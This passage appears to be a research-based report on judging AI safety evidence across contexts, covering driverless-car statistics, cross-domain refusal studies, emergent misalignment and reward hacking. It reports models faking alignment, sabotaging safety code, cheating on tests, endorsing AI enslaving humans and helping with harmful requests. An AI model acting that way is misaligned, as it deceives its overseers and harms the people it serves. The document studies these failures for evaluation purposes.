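The figure of 275 million miles leaves out what engineers already knew about the car. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) includes this knowledge using Bayes' theorem. Ordinary Bayesian calculations need a probability for every possible death rate, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few beliefs that engineers can defend, and finds the least favourable set of probabilities that fits them.

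Suppose they are 90 per cent confident, before any road tests, that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. In the least favourable case, the car is exactly 100 times safer if they are right and only slightly worse than a human driver if they are wrong, because a car that is barely too dangerous is the hardest to detect. The odds that they are right start at 9 to 1. To reach 95 per cent confidence, the road tests must raise those odds to 19 to 1, a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1.

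Each mile without a death is very slightly more likely if the car is safe. After n such miles, the odds that the car is safe grow by a factor of about e^(dn), where d is the difference between the two death rates, 0.0000000108 per mile. The factor reaches 2.1 after 69 million miles, about a quarter of the RAND figure. If the engineers begin with only 10 per cent confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the test takes 476 million miles.

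Most of the saving comes from the initial 90 per cent, so an assessor should ask where that figure came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a driverless car could have a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop without using machine learning. Engineers can verify such a system by established methods and look up how often systems that passed similar checks later turned out to have dangerous faults. A general benchmark score would be a much weaker basis for the figure, because nobody has a record of how often systems with that score proved 100 times safer than people.

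### Moving the evidence to a new city

Suppose the car has driven those 69 million miles in one city without a death, and the company wants to operate it in another. The engineers believe the new city is no more dangerous for the car, but they aren't certain. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles the car would need to drive there without a death to support the same claim.

| Confidence that the new city is no more dangerous | Further miles needed |
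|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0 |
| 99 per cent | 19 million |
| 80 per cent | 170 million |

A doubt of one percentage point adds 19 million miles to the distance required. At 80 per cent confidence, the new city needs more than twice as many miles as the first one did, even though the engineers now have extra evidence. This is because their strong belief about the backup system applied to the first city, and they have stated only that the second is probably no worse. If they could defend the original 90 per cent for the new city too, they could start again there and need only 69 million miles.

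Under the least favourable assumptions, the 20 per cent doubt consists entirely of the case in which the car is extremely safe in the first city but not in the second. A very long safe record in the first city fits the hypothesis that the car is almost perfect there, so more driving there would eventually make this case more probable and reduce confidence in the car's safety in the second city. Driving in the second city, or finding evidence about how the two cities differ, would address the problem.

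Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the usual practice of accepting all the old evidence or none of it. In their example, a car has driven through one city in autumn and winter, and the company wants to show that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 traffic scenarios in spring and summer. Because the share of difficult scenarios falls from 14 per cent to 9 per cent between the two periods, they assume 90 per cent confidence that the car is no less safe in the later period.

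With 200 successful summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the conservative confidence in the claim is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 successful winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 per cent, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. More winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer driving is different.

The figure of 120 depends on the assumed 90 per cent, which a smaller share of difficult scenarios supports only moderately. The car might cope well with rain but badly with the groups of cyclists who appear in June. If the company knew the failure rate for each kind of scenario, it could reweight the rates for the summer mix, but a test without failures gives only an upper bound on each rate.

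The company also needs records detailed enough to reuse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that decides whether to let a driverless car continue or to intervene. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and misses two dangers. If dangers were ten times as common on a new route, but still rare, it would miss about 20 in 50,000 decisions, and the number of needless interventions would hardly change. Someone who knew that the monitor had made four errors, but not which kind, could predict anything from four to 40 errors on the new route.

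Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious assumptions about the missing details can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Interventions can also be hard to classify, because when a car brakes and no accident follows, somebody has to work out what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

### When the model changes

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) advises that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. Engineers can relax this rule for conventional programs because they can often find out what a change affects. In Ladkin's story, after the failure in the hot plant, the supplier rewrites the code that stores error reports and leaves the code that calculates temperatures alone. It then checks that the two parts do not interfere with each other and keeps its earlier analysis of the temperature calculations.

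A trained network rarely has such a boundary. Retraining it on pictures of snow can alter millions of internal numbers that also help it recognise pedestrians in sunshine. Engineers cannot tell by inspecting the changes whether it still performs as well in sunshine. They can repeat the old tests, but if the previous version's safety record came from 69 million miles of driving, they would have to drive that distance again.

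Frequent updates make this worse. The RAND report's fleet of 100 cars covers about 1.8 million miles a month. If the company retrains the model every month and discards the old evidence each time, the upper bound on the death rate never falls below about 164 per 100 million miles, 150 times the human rate. To lower that bound, the company has to carry some evidence from one version to the next. The calculation for a new version is the same as for a new city. At 99 per cent confidence that the new version is no worse, the company needs 19 million more miles, which would take this fleet over ten months.

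A simple backup system can reduce the problem. If it prevents most accidents whatever the network does, the car's overall safety may change little from version to version. Zhao and colleagues suggest this as a possible argument but note that a new version can make different mistakes, including some the backup system was not designed to catch.

### Standards for AI in vehicles and aircraft

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a camera losing power. ISO 21448 covers risks that arise even when the system works as designed, such as a camera and its software failing to recognise a person carrying a mattress. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI components, and UL 4600 sets out how to scrutinise the evidence that an autonomous vehicle is safe. Salako and Muhammad describe ISO/PAS 8800 as a framework for building convincing safety claims about AI within the vehicle, so a company that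 follows it still has to produce the argument and the evidence itself.

Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* lists "relevant service experience" under DO-254, the standard for aircraft electronics, as a concept similar to proven in use. DO-178 is harder to apply to machine learning because it expects engineers to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, which nobody can do for the individual numbers inside a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not those that act on their own.

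### From software to physical design

A vendor might offer an AI model's record in programming as evidence that it can help design cars and bridges. Several newer benchmarks test engineering design directly. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) introduced EngDesign, which sets design problems in nine areas, including mechanical systems, structures, analogue circuits, control systems and robotics. Simulation software checks whether each design works, so a model gets no credit for a design that sounds plausible but fails.

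*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes other engineering benchmarks. CADBench tests whether models can write scripts for the drawing software that mechanical engineers use, ElecBench covers power grid operation and fault diagnosis, and AeroManufacturing-QA tests expertise in aerospace manufacturing. A good score on AeroManufacturing-QA is evidence that a model knows about manufacturing, but weaker evidence that it can design a part that can be manufactured.

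Some programming skills should carry over to engineering, such as keeping track of many requirements and noticing that a result is impossible. But a model can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again within seconds, which most physical design doesn't allow. Even a model that usually fails can succeed at programming if it tries often enough and good tests show which attempt worked. An engineer can't build several bridges to find out which design works. METR's finding that self-driving improved much more slowly than software is a further reason for caution, although driving is a different task from design.

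Simulation gives physical design part of the same advantage, since an AI model can try ten bridges on a computer. The reliability of the approved designs then depends on both the simulator and the model. Suppose that a simulator passes every sound design and wrongly passes 5 per cent of the unsound ones. If 300 of a model's 1,000 designs are sound, the simulator also passes 35 unsound ones, so about one in ten of the approved designs is unsound. If only 50 are sound, it also passes about 48 unsound ones, so nearly half of the approved designs are unsound.

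Software tests can miss faults too, but they run the actual program, whereas a structural simulation runs a description of the bridge that relies on assumptions about the strength of the ground and the quality of the welds. The gap between simulation and reality is probably small for digital chips, whose behaviour engineers can simulate closely, and larger for structures. EngDesign includes both kinds of problem, so an office that designs structures should use the structural design score instead of the average over all nine areas.

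The office in the earlier examples has an easier task because it wants a system to check load calculations and already has the calculations for bridges it has built. It could take 300 of these calculations from different projects, remove one load from each, and count how many omissions the system finds. If the system found all 300, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate of missed loads would be 1 per cent for bridges and omissions like those in the test.

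## Does safe behaviour in one domain hold in another?

The engineering office's test counts mistakes, but a system can also do harm by competently carrying out a harmful request. Someone at the hospital might ask how to hide a drug error from a patient's family, and someone at the law firm might ask how to keep a damaging document from the court. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and often test them on general ones, such as requests for help building a bomb. The hospital needs to know whether a model that refuses those will also refuse to falsify a patient's record.

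### Seven kinds of harm

*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested five open models, which anyone can download and run, on seven kinds of harm. Each kind had 20 scenarios in two versions. One version asked the model to identify the harm and suggest protections, and the other asked for help committing it. An AI judge rated from 1 to 5 how much harmful guidance each answer gave, and Bugaud counted a rating of 3 or more as compliance. Bugaud then put the same scenarios to five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows how often the models complied when asked to help commit the harm.

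| Kind of harm | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 0.0% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 3.7% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Labour exploitation | 49.7% | 3.7% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 9.4% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large among the open models. Llama 3.3, for example, complied with 51.7 per cent of the requests about surveillance but refused all 60 about environmental crime, which were three attempts at each of 20 scenarios. Even if only the 20 scenarios count as independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on its compliance rate for environmental crime is about 14 per cent.

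The closed models complied much less often, with averages ranging from 0.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6 per cent for GPT-4.1. Scientific fraud and surveillance were again the two worst areas, and Bugaud concludes that the pattern is the same at lower rates of compliance. However, two models account for most of this pattern. GPT-4.1 complied with 35 per cent of requests in both areas and GPT-5.2 with 40.4 per cent of those about scientific fraud, while none of the three Claude models exceeded 6.7 per cent in any area. Bugaud also tested the closed models through GitHub Copilot, a coding product with its own instructions and filters, so the results are for the models and Copilot together. The models alone might comply more often.

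The kind of harm accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in the open models' compliance, differences between scenarios within one kind of harm for 26 per cent, and the choice of model for only 15 per cent. The models' ranking was more stable across kinds of harm than their compliance rates were, and the average rank correlation between two kinds of harm was 0.68. Llama 3.3 had the lowest average compliance and Mistral Nemo the highest. The correlation is rough because it is based on only five models, but it suggests that a buyer with results from one area can judge which of two models will be safer in another area more confidently than how often that model will comply there.

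Bugaud chose the seven areas to differ from one another, including in whether US law treats the harm as a crime with its own statute and enforcement agency. The 71-point range among the open models therefore shows how large a difference can be but isn't an estimate of the usual difference. The areas are also kinds of harm rather than professional sectors, so a hospital might encounter corruption in purchasing, fraud in research and surveillance of staff.

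Even a single area can be too broad to describe with one compliance rate. Within labour exploitation, the open models refused every request about exploiting migrant workers but complied with 84.4 per cent of those about monitoring employees. Monitoring employees is legal in many places, so part of this gap may reflect disagreement about what a model should refuse. The models also tended to help more with requests that resembled ordinary technical or managerial work. Bugaud used only one wording for each request, so the results cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of the presentation.

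A test that only asks models to recognise harm would have missed most of these failures. In 79 per cent of the combinations of model and surveillance scenario, the model identified the harm correctly in one version and gave substantial help in the other, compared with 4 per cent for trafficking. The study's main weakness is that no person checked the ratings. However, in a sample of 140 answers, a second AI judge agreed with the first 94.9 per cent of the time on whether the model had complied.

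### Requests that break professional rules

*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models directly on requests from professional sectors. The researchers wrote 2,635 requests that would break the ethical codes of American doctors and lawyers or the international code of financial analysts, such as a request to show clients only the profitable years of an investment. Three experts in the field had to agree that each request was harmful. Two AI judges rated the answers of 19 models from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

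GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both general models, were among the safest in all three fields. Several models specialised for law or finance were the least safe. When asked how to leak a client's confidential information without getting caught, GPT-4o refused, but DISC-LawLLM, a legal model, offered suggestions. Hui and colleagues think that such models treat an unethical request as an ordinary question from a client. The comparison is biased against specialised models, because most of those tested were small and already old in 2025, and they may have had little safety training to begin with. Two specialised models, one financial and one medical, also did fairly well.

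A model can pass a general safety test and do badly on a professional one. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general model, on two collections of plainly harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to 2.2 per cent of one and 0.6 per cent of the other. On GUARDSET-X, a collection based on the safety policies of particular fields, its answers to harmful requests had an average harmfulness rating of 3.9 out of 5 in law and 4.3 in finance.

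The rating also depended heavily on the choice of professional test. The same model averaged only 1.9 on TRIDENT's financial requests. A bank that saw only one of the two results could have concluded either that the model mostly refuses to help with financial misconduct or that it mostly helps.

Wu and colleagues also tried to improve the model without collecting examples of good answers. They gave one copy the written rules for a field and trained a second copy, which could not see the rules, to answer as the first did. This lowered the average rating on GUARDSET-X to 2.1 in law and 2.2 in finance, and the model still answered nearly all harmless requests. The remaining harm is considerable, but written professional rules can evidently help extend safe behaviour to a field that general training has covered badly.

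### Dangerous medical requests

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested models on 1,100 dangerous medical requests, divided equally among ten categories such as covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and harm to an unborn child. About 40 per cent were presented as professional requests. An OpenAI model judged whether each answer contained unsafe medical content, and medical experts reviewed some of its judgments.

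| Model | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.8% |
| Grok-4.3 | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.9% |

A model's average rate of unsafe answers can obscure failures concentrated in one category. Grok-4.3 gave unsafe answers to 75.5 per cent of the requests in a category that presented questions about chemical or biological weapons as medical ones. This category accounted for about 83 of its 96 unsafe answers. If Li and colleagues had left it out, the model's overall rate would have been about 1.3 per cent, and nothing in the other nine categories would have suggested such a high rate in the tenth.

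The requests are much more dangerous than most that a hospital's system would receive, so the figures are weak evidence of how often it would answer unsafely in ordinary use. They are more useful for deciding which requests to test or block.

Some companies put a separate filter in front of the model. Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, blocked 98.6 per cent of the dangerous requests, but it also blocked 7.4 per cent of 1,000 legitimate clinical questions. If one in 1,000 of a hospital's queries were dangerous, the filter would block about 75 of every 1,000 queries, and about 74 of those would be legitimate. OpenAI's general moderation filter blocked 0.2 per cent of the legitimate questions, but it missed more than half of the dangerous ones. A filter that works well on general conversation may therefore need different settings or training in a hospital.

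### How specialisation can weaken safety training

Developers usually specialise a model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on examples from one field. If every example is an ordinary medical question with a helpful answer, the training rewards answering and never rewards refusing. It also changes some of the internal numbers that earlier safety training adjusted. The model can therefore become less likely to refuse, even though none of the new examples is harmful.

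How much safety a model loses when a developer specialises it depends on the method. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6 per cent of Li and colleagues' requests. The rate was 61.2 per cent for one medical model from the same family and 4.8 per cent for another. A hospital that buys a specialised model therefore can't rely on the safety results of the general model it came from, but specialisation hasn't necessarily made the model dangerous.

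Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, looked for the cause inside the network and tried to repair it. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers as the model reads a request. The refusal direction is the difference between the average list for harmful requests and the average list for harmless ones. Adding more of this direction makes the model more likely to refuse, and removing it makes refusal less likely. In a medical version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, the layer they studied produced about a quarter less of the refusal direction for harmful requests than the same layer in the original model.

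The repair changes one layer so that it strengthens the signal. If h is the layer's usual output and r is the refusal direction of the original model, the new output is

h′ = h + βr, where β = α × rᵀΠh

The researchers choose the strength α, and Π keeps only the part of h that harmful requests activate most. The product rᵀΠh measures how far that part already points in the refusal direction. It should be close to zero for a harmless request, which leaves the output almost unchanged. The table shows how often the specialised models failed to refuse before the repair, and how often they failed to refuse in their own field afterwards.

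| Specialised model | General harmful requests | Harmful requests in its own field | Own field, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0.0% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 0.0% | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0.0% | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1.0% | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21.0% | 71.8% | 7.0% |

The medical Llama 2 refused all 100 general requests but failed on 28.8 per cent of the medical ones. Someone who checked only its general safety after fine-tuning would have found nothing wrong. The table compares each specialised model only with its repaired version, so the original Llama 2 may already have had part of this weakness.

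The repair used no medical, legal or financial examples, yet it improved refusal in all three fields. This is good evidence that refusal in different fields depends partly on a shared mechanism, which is the kind of connecting fact that Norton's theory requires. The sharing has limits, because the repaired medical model still failed on 11.6 per cent of medical requests, and the financial Llama 2 hardly improved. Both original models are small and old, so the repair may not work as well on current models.

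### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly when nobody has asked it to. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On eight questions unrelated to code, the model then gave disturbing answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. Broad misbehaviour that follows narrow training is now called "emergent misalignment".

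Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and these did not become misaligned in this way. Neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The researchers concluded that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. Later evidence for this is mixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a study of open models in which training on the classroom version also made the models significantly worse.

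Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions behind the 20 per cent figure afterwards, because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences for the models to complete, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model continued with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a description of a murder after training on insecure code.

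The effect was confirmed in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both of their training runs. These two models each have more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models generally showed a stronger effect (r = 0.67). A safe result for a small model is therefore weak evidence that a larger model from the same family is safe.

The misbehaviour also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding task after eight of the 40 steps, before its answers to other questions became detectably worse. Stopping training at the right point avoided the problem in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. A company that fine-tunes a model can use early stopping in this way only if it tests behaviour outside its own field during training.

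### Bad medical and financial advice

Later researchers replaced the insecure code with bad advice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), one version of a model learned from bad medical advice, one from bad financial advice and one from bad sports advice. Each version then answered 168 questions from outside its training field, eight times per question. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8 per cent for the medical version, 34.5 per cent for the financial version and 27.3 per cent for the sports version. A hospital could in principle cause something similar by fine-tuning a model on old records full of mistakes, though real records would also contain much good advice.

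Whether training makes a model misaligned can depend on the field the training examples come from. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but gave misaligned answers about 42 per cent of the time after training on medical data. A developer who had tested only the insecure code would have wrongly concluded that the model was resistant to misalignment.

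Some of the lower misalignment rates in this literature may mean little. *Position* (2026) describes models trained only on unusual tastes, with no malicious content. The usual scoring rule classed 5.9 per cent of their coherent answers as misaligned after training on artistic preferences and 4.5 per cent after training on toilet humour. Another study had reported 4.0 per cent after training on insecure code. Either harmless training can also cause misalignment or the rule counts some merely odd answers as misaligned. In both cases, a rate of a few per cent is not evidence that harmful content has spread unless a comparable model trained on harmless data has a clearly lower rate.

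Fine-tuning can also damage a model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that all eight open models tested gave fewer coherent answers after fine-tuning. Deception rose in all eight, but they had been deceptive in 46 to 70 per cent of cases before the training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that the effect is sensitive to superficial features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were equalised, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

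Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour varied between questions, and that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how badly it would answer afterwards. A handful of questions therefore gives a poor estimate of the overall rate.

Putting bad examples in a model's instructions is probably less risky for a hospital than retraining the model on them. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of seven open models with between eight and 128 such examples. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 3 per cent, except in one model given dangerous sports advice, where it reached 9.6 per cent. However, Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work that found rates of 2 to 17 per cent with medical and security examples.

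### Cheating in training

A model may also learn bad behaviour without any bad examples, when developers reward it for success on tasks that a program scores. If the program has a flaw, the model can earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, it can make a test pass when the code doesn't work. A law firm that uses the model for research might care about such cheating only if it affects how the model behaves outside programming.

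In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this using programming tasks from the company's real training. They first taught a model about possible cheats, then rewarded it for passing the tests. Once it had learned to cheat, it also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage it about 12 per cent of the time.

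Anthropic's researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training based on conversations. It behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This is perhaps the study's most worrying result for a buyer, who can easily observe good behaviour in a chat window but may want the system for agent work. Safety training on a wider variety of tasks reduced the problem.

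Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the cheat is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but the misbehaviour doesn't spread to other situations, probably because cheating with permission doesn't train it to act like a dishonest assistant in general.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment outside Anthropic with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. They scored misalignment by combining results from automated audits and two invented office scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where 0 is best. Models that never learned to cheat showed no increase during training, and inoculation prompting kept the scores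 of cheating models almost as low.

Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the problem by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described such cheating as useful to developers. The model then praised cheating when asked about it and defended that view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, its scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. Its answers about its own views hadn't predicted this, so a buyer shouldn't treat a model's stated values as evidence of how it will behave after further training.

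Other results limit how much anyone can rely on these remedies. Jose and Stastny report that an earlier outside replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study in which three remedies made misbehaviour less common but left some of it hidden until certain prompts, some of them harmless, brought it out. A company that repeats its usual tests after applying a remedy may therefore miss misbehaviour that occurs only in situations the tests leave out.

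### What one failure can and cannot show

If a vendor claims that its model never helps users break the law, one failure in any field refutes the claim, but a thousand refusals in medicine could not prove it. This asymmetry applies only to claims that something never happens, and most useful safety claims are about rates. Suppose the vendor claims instead that fewer than one in 10,000 harmful requests succeed. If the true rate is exactly one in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 20 independent trials is about 0.2 per cent (1 − 0.9999²⁰), so a single failure would be strong evidence against the claim. In 10,000 trials the chance is about 63 per cent, so a single failure would not be surprising.

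A failure in one field also does not establish the failure rate in another. GPT-4.1 complied with 35 per cent of Bugaud's requests about surveillance and none of those about corruption. A hospital that knew only the surveillance figure would have reason to doubt the model and test it on requests about purchasing, but not to expect it to comply with 35 per cent of them.

Anyone who cites a failure has to specify which model failed. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and their result shows that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour. It doesn't show that the GPT-4o OpenAI released would give the same answers. The result is directly relevant if the hospital plans to fine-tune the model it buys. Otherwise, it is mainly a reason to ask how the vendor trained the model.

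The repair by Chhabra and colleagues worked across fields because refusal has a partly shared cause. A model that refuses in six fields is therefore still probably more likely to refuse in a seventh than one that complies in all six. The difference depends on how closely the seventh field resembles the others. Anyone relying on results from the six should first look for the requests most likely to break the pattern, such as those that resemble legitimate work in the new field.

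### Safety scores that follow capability

Many safety benchmarks test something other than refusal, such as whether a model repeats common misconceptions or recognises that an action is wrong. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such tests measure anything beyond general ability. It gave each of dozens of models a single capability score, taken from the main dimension in the models' results on ordinary benchmarks, and correlated these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks.

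Many of the correlations were high, including those for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and ETHICS, a test of moral judgment. So a developer could raise its scores on these tests just by building a more capable model, and present the gain as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. But more capable models did worse on a test that penalizes knowledge useful for making weapons.

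A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models make fewer dangerous dosing errors, patients benefit even if nobody worked on safety specifically. But buyers can be misled if they treat the safety score as separate evidence. If a hospital already knows that a model reasons well, a high score on a test that mostly measures reasoning adds little evidence about whether the model will refuse to falsify a record.

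Work since 2024 supports part of this finding. Desai and colleagues found a link between BBQ accuracy and reasoning, which fits it. But they also found that safety tests with the same label disagreed, which would be surprising if all such tests measured capability. Li and colleagues' results on dangerous medical requests don't follow capability closely either. GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers more often than the older GPT-5.3, and the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave them less often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far more capable model.

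A hospital choosing a model can partly separate safety from general ability by comparing models with nearly the same capability scores. If one refuses far more of the hospital's harmful test requests than another, general ability is unlikely to explain the difference. The hospital should also check that the model that refuses more still answers legitimate clinical questions, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests.

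## Who must supply the evidence for each sector?

Different organisations hold different parts of the evidence, so buyers and lawmakers have to decide who should collect each part and who should receive it. A hospital can write its own harmful requests and count how many the model refuses, but it can't learn from that test whether the vendor plans to replace the model next month. The vendor knows its plans but has never seen the hospital's letters.

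### What developers and deployers can each observe

A developer trains a model or builds a system, and a deployer uses the system in its own work. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* divides responsibility for the evidence between them according to what each can observe. The developer can identify the exact version it tested, describe the questions and the scoring, report known failures, and list the product changes that would make the results outdated. Only the deployer can sample its own requests, watch its staff review the output, and record whether an error reached a patient or client.

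The hospital also needs the vendor to tell it when the model, its filters or its search tool changes, and to give it enough detail about the settings to keep the tested version fixed. The vendor needs to hear from the hospital about failures that its own tests missed. An independent evaluator can test both the model and the workflow, but cannot tell from a product's name what data the model was trained on or how a ward checks its letters.

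Sometimes nobody collects the evidence. Suppose a vendor claims that the discharge letters its system drafts reduce readmissions. The vendor doesn't see patients after they leave, and the hospital doesn't record which letters the system drafted. Reynolds considers such a claim defective until somebody can test it. The hospital could make this claim testable by adding one field to its records to mark the letters the system drafted.

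Reynolds holds developers responsible for the uses they advertise and for foreseeable failures when others build on their products. Deployers remain responsible for their own decisions. A contract can require a hospital to pay for errors in a new version of the model even if the hospital doesn't know what the vendor changed.

After an update, the hospital can keep its scoring rules, its definition of an eligible letter and its reference answers, but it needs new evidence about the letters themselves if the model has changed materially. If the vendor won't explain what changed or let customers stay on the old version, Reynolds recommends a narrower or conditional approval. For example, the hospital might let the system suggest wording but not draft whole letters.

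### What a developer has to report

A single total is rarely detailed enough for a deployer. Suppose 100 of the vendor's 500 questions concern law and the model answers 88 of them correctly. That score is more useful to the law firm than the overall 90 per cent, but it can still hide a serious weakness. The model might get ten of the 20 questions that depend on a recent change in the law wrong (50 per cent), but only two of the other 80 (2.5 per cent).

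The firm can discover this only if the vendor reports each question's type and result. With 20 questions, the 95 per cent interval for the higher rate runs from about 27 to 73 per cent, so 50 per cent is only a rough estimate, but the firm now knows which of its own requests to test first.

Reynolds also wants developers to keep the results of repeated attempts. An average of 80 per cent over five attempts could mean that the model always answers the same four fifths of the questions correctly and always fails the rest, or that it has an 80 per cent chance of success on every attempt at every question. Taking the majority answer from five attempts would not improve accuracy in the first case, but would raise it to about 94 per cent in the second if the attempts are independent. An engineering office that planned to run each check several times would need to know which case applied.

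It also matters why a model fails a safety question. The model might lack knowledge, the policy might be ambiguous, the instructions might conflict, or the judge might be inconsistent. A hospital could fix conflicting instructions itself more easily than it could supply missing medical knowledge.

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Future models may memorise published questions, and the answers may contain private or commercially sensitive material. Reynolds accepts alternatives such as controlled access, an independent auditor or detailed summary data, as long as someone can check the deployer's claim. For the law firm, a table of errors by question type and cause might be enough.

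### What a system card offers a deployer

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests and the safety decisions that followed. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that, without its safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced people who wanted to cause harm. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

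The first finding is about what the model can do, so it is relevant to any product that contains the same model. A hospital with a research laboratory therefore has reason to ask whether the product it is buying has the same safeguards as Anthropic's own service, and who can switch them off. The law firm and the engineering office could ask the same questions and protect their accounts against theft.

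Neither finding helps the three buyers much with their ordinary work. The hospital still needs to know how often a letter contains a dangerous dose, and whether the safeguards block a toxicologist's legitimate questions. The law firm needs to know how often the system misses a controlling judgment, and the engineering office needs to know how often it misses a load. All three have to find out how many of these errors their own staff would catch.

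The judgment about the threshold also depends on where Anthropic set it. *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, from the Society for Computers & Law, describes evidence to British MPs that developers apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their systems meet them. A deployer therefore can't assume that two models are equally safe because both developers report "below the threshold".

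### Guidelines for trials with people

Randomised trials like those with law students can show how much a system improves people's work, which benchmark results and a deployer's records usually don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes five principles and 33 guidelines for such trials.

Researchers should state which people, tasks, organisations and version of the AI their findings cover, and what further evidence would extend them. A single trial is evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general. For the trial at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, researchers would mention the coaching that staff received, so that a clinic that couldn't offer coaching would know it needed evidence about using the AI without it.

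Other advice deals with problems specific to AI. People in the comparison group, who are supposed to work without AI, may secretly use a chatbot. If AI raises the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent but a fifth of the comparison group uses it, that group will score 52 per cent and the trial will show a gain of eight points instead of ten. The vendor may also update the model during the trial, so the researchers have to keep to one version, which may require the vendor's help.

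For new causal claims, the guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. To keep an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a given size, a simple trial would need about 70 per cent more participants. The stricter threshold would protect buyers from some false findings, but fewer hospitals and law firms could afford to run a trial. Even when a study states its scope carefully, someone who knows both the original hospital and the new one has to judge whether they are similar enough for the result to apply.

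### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

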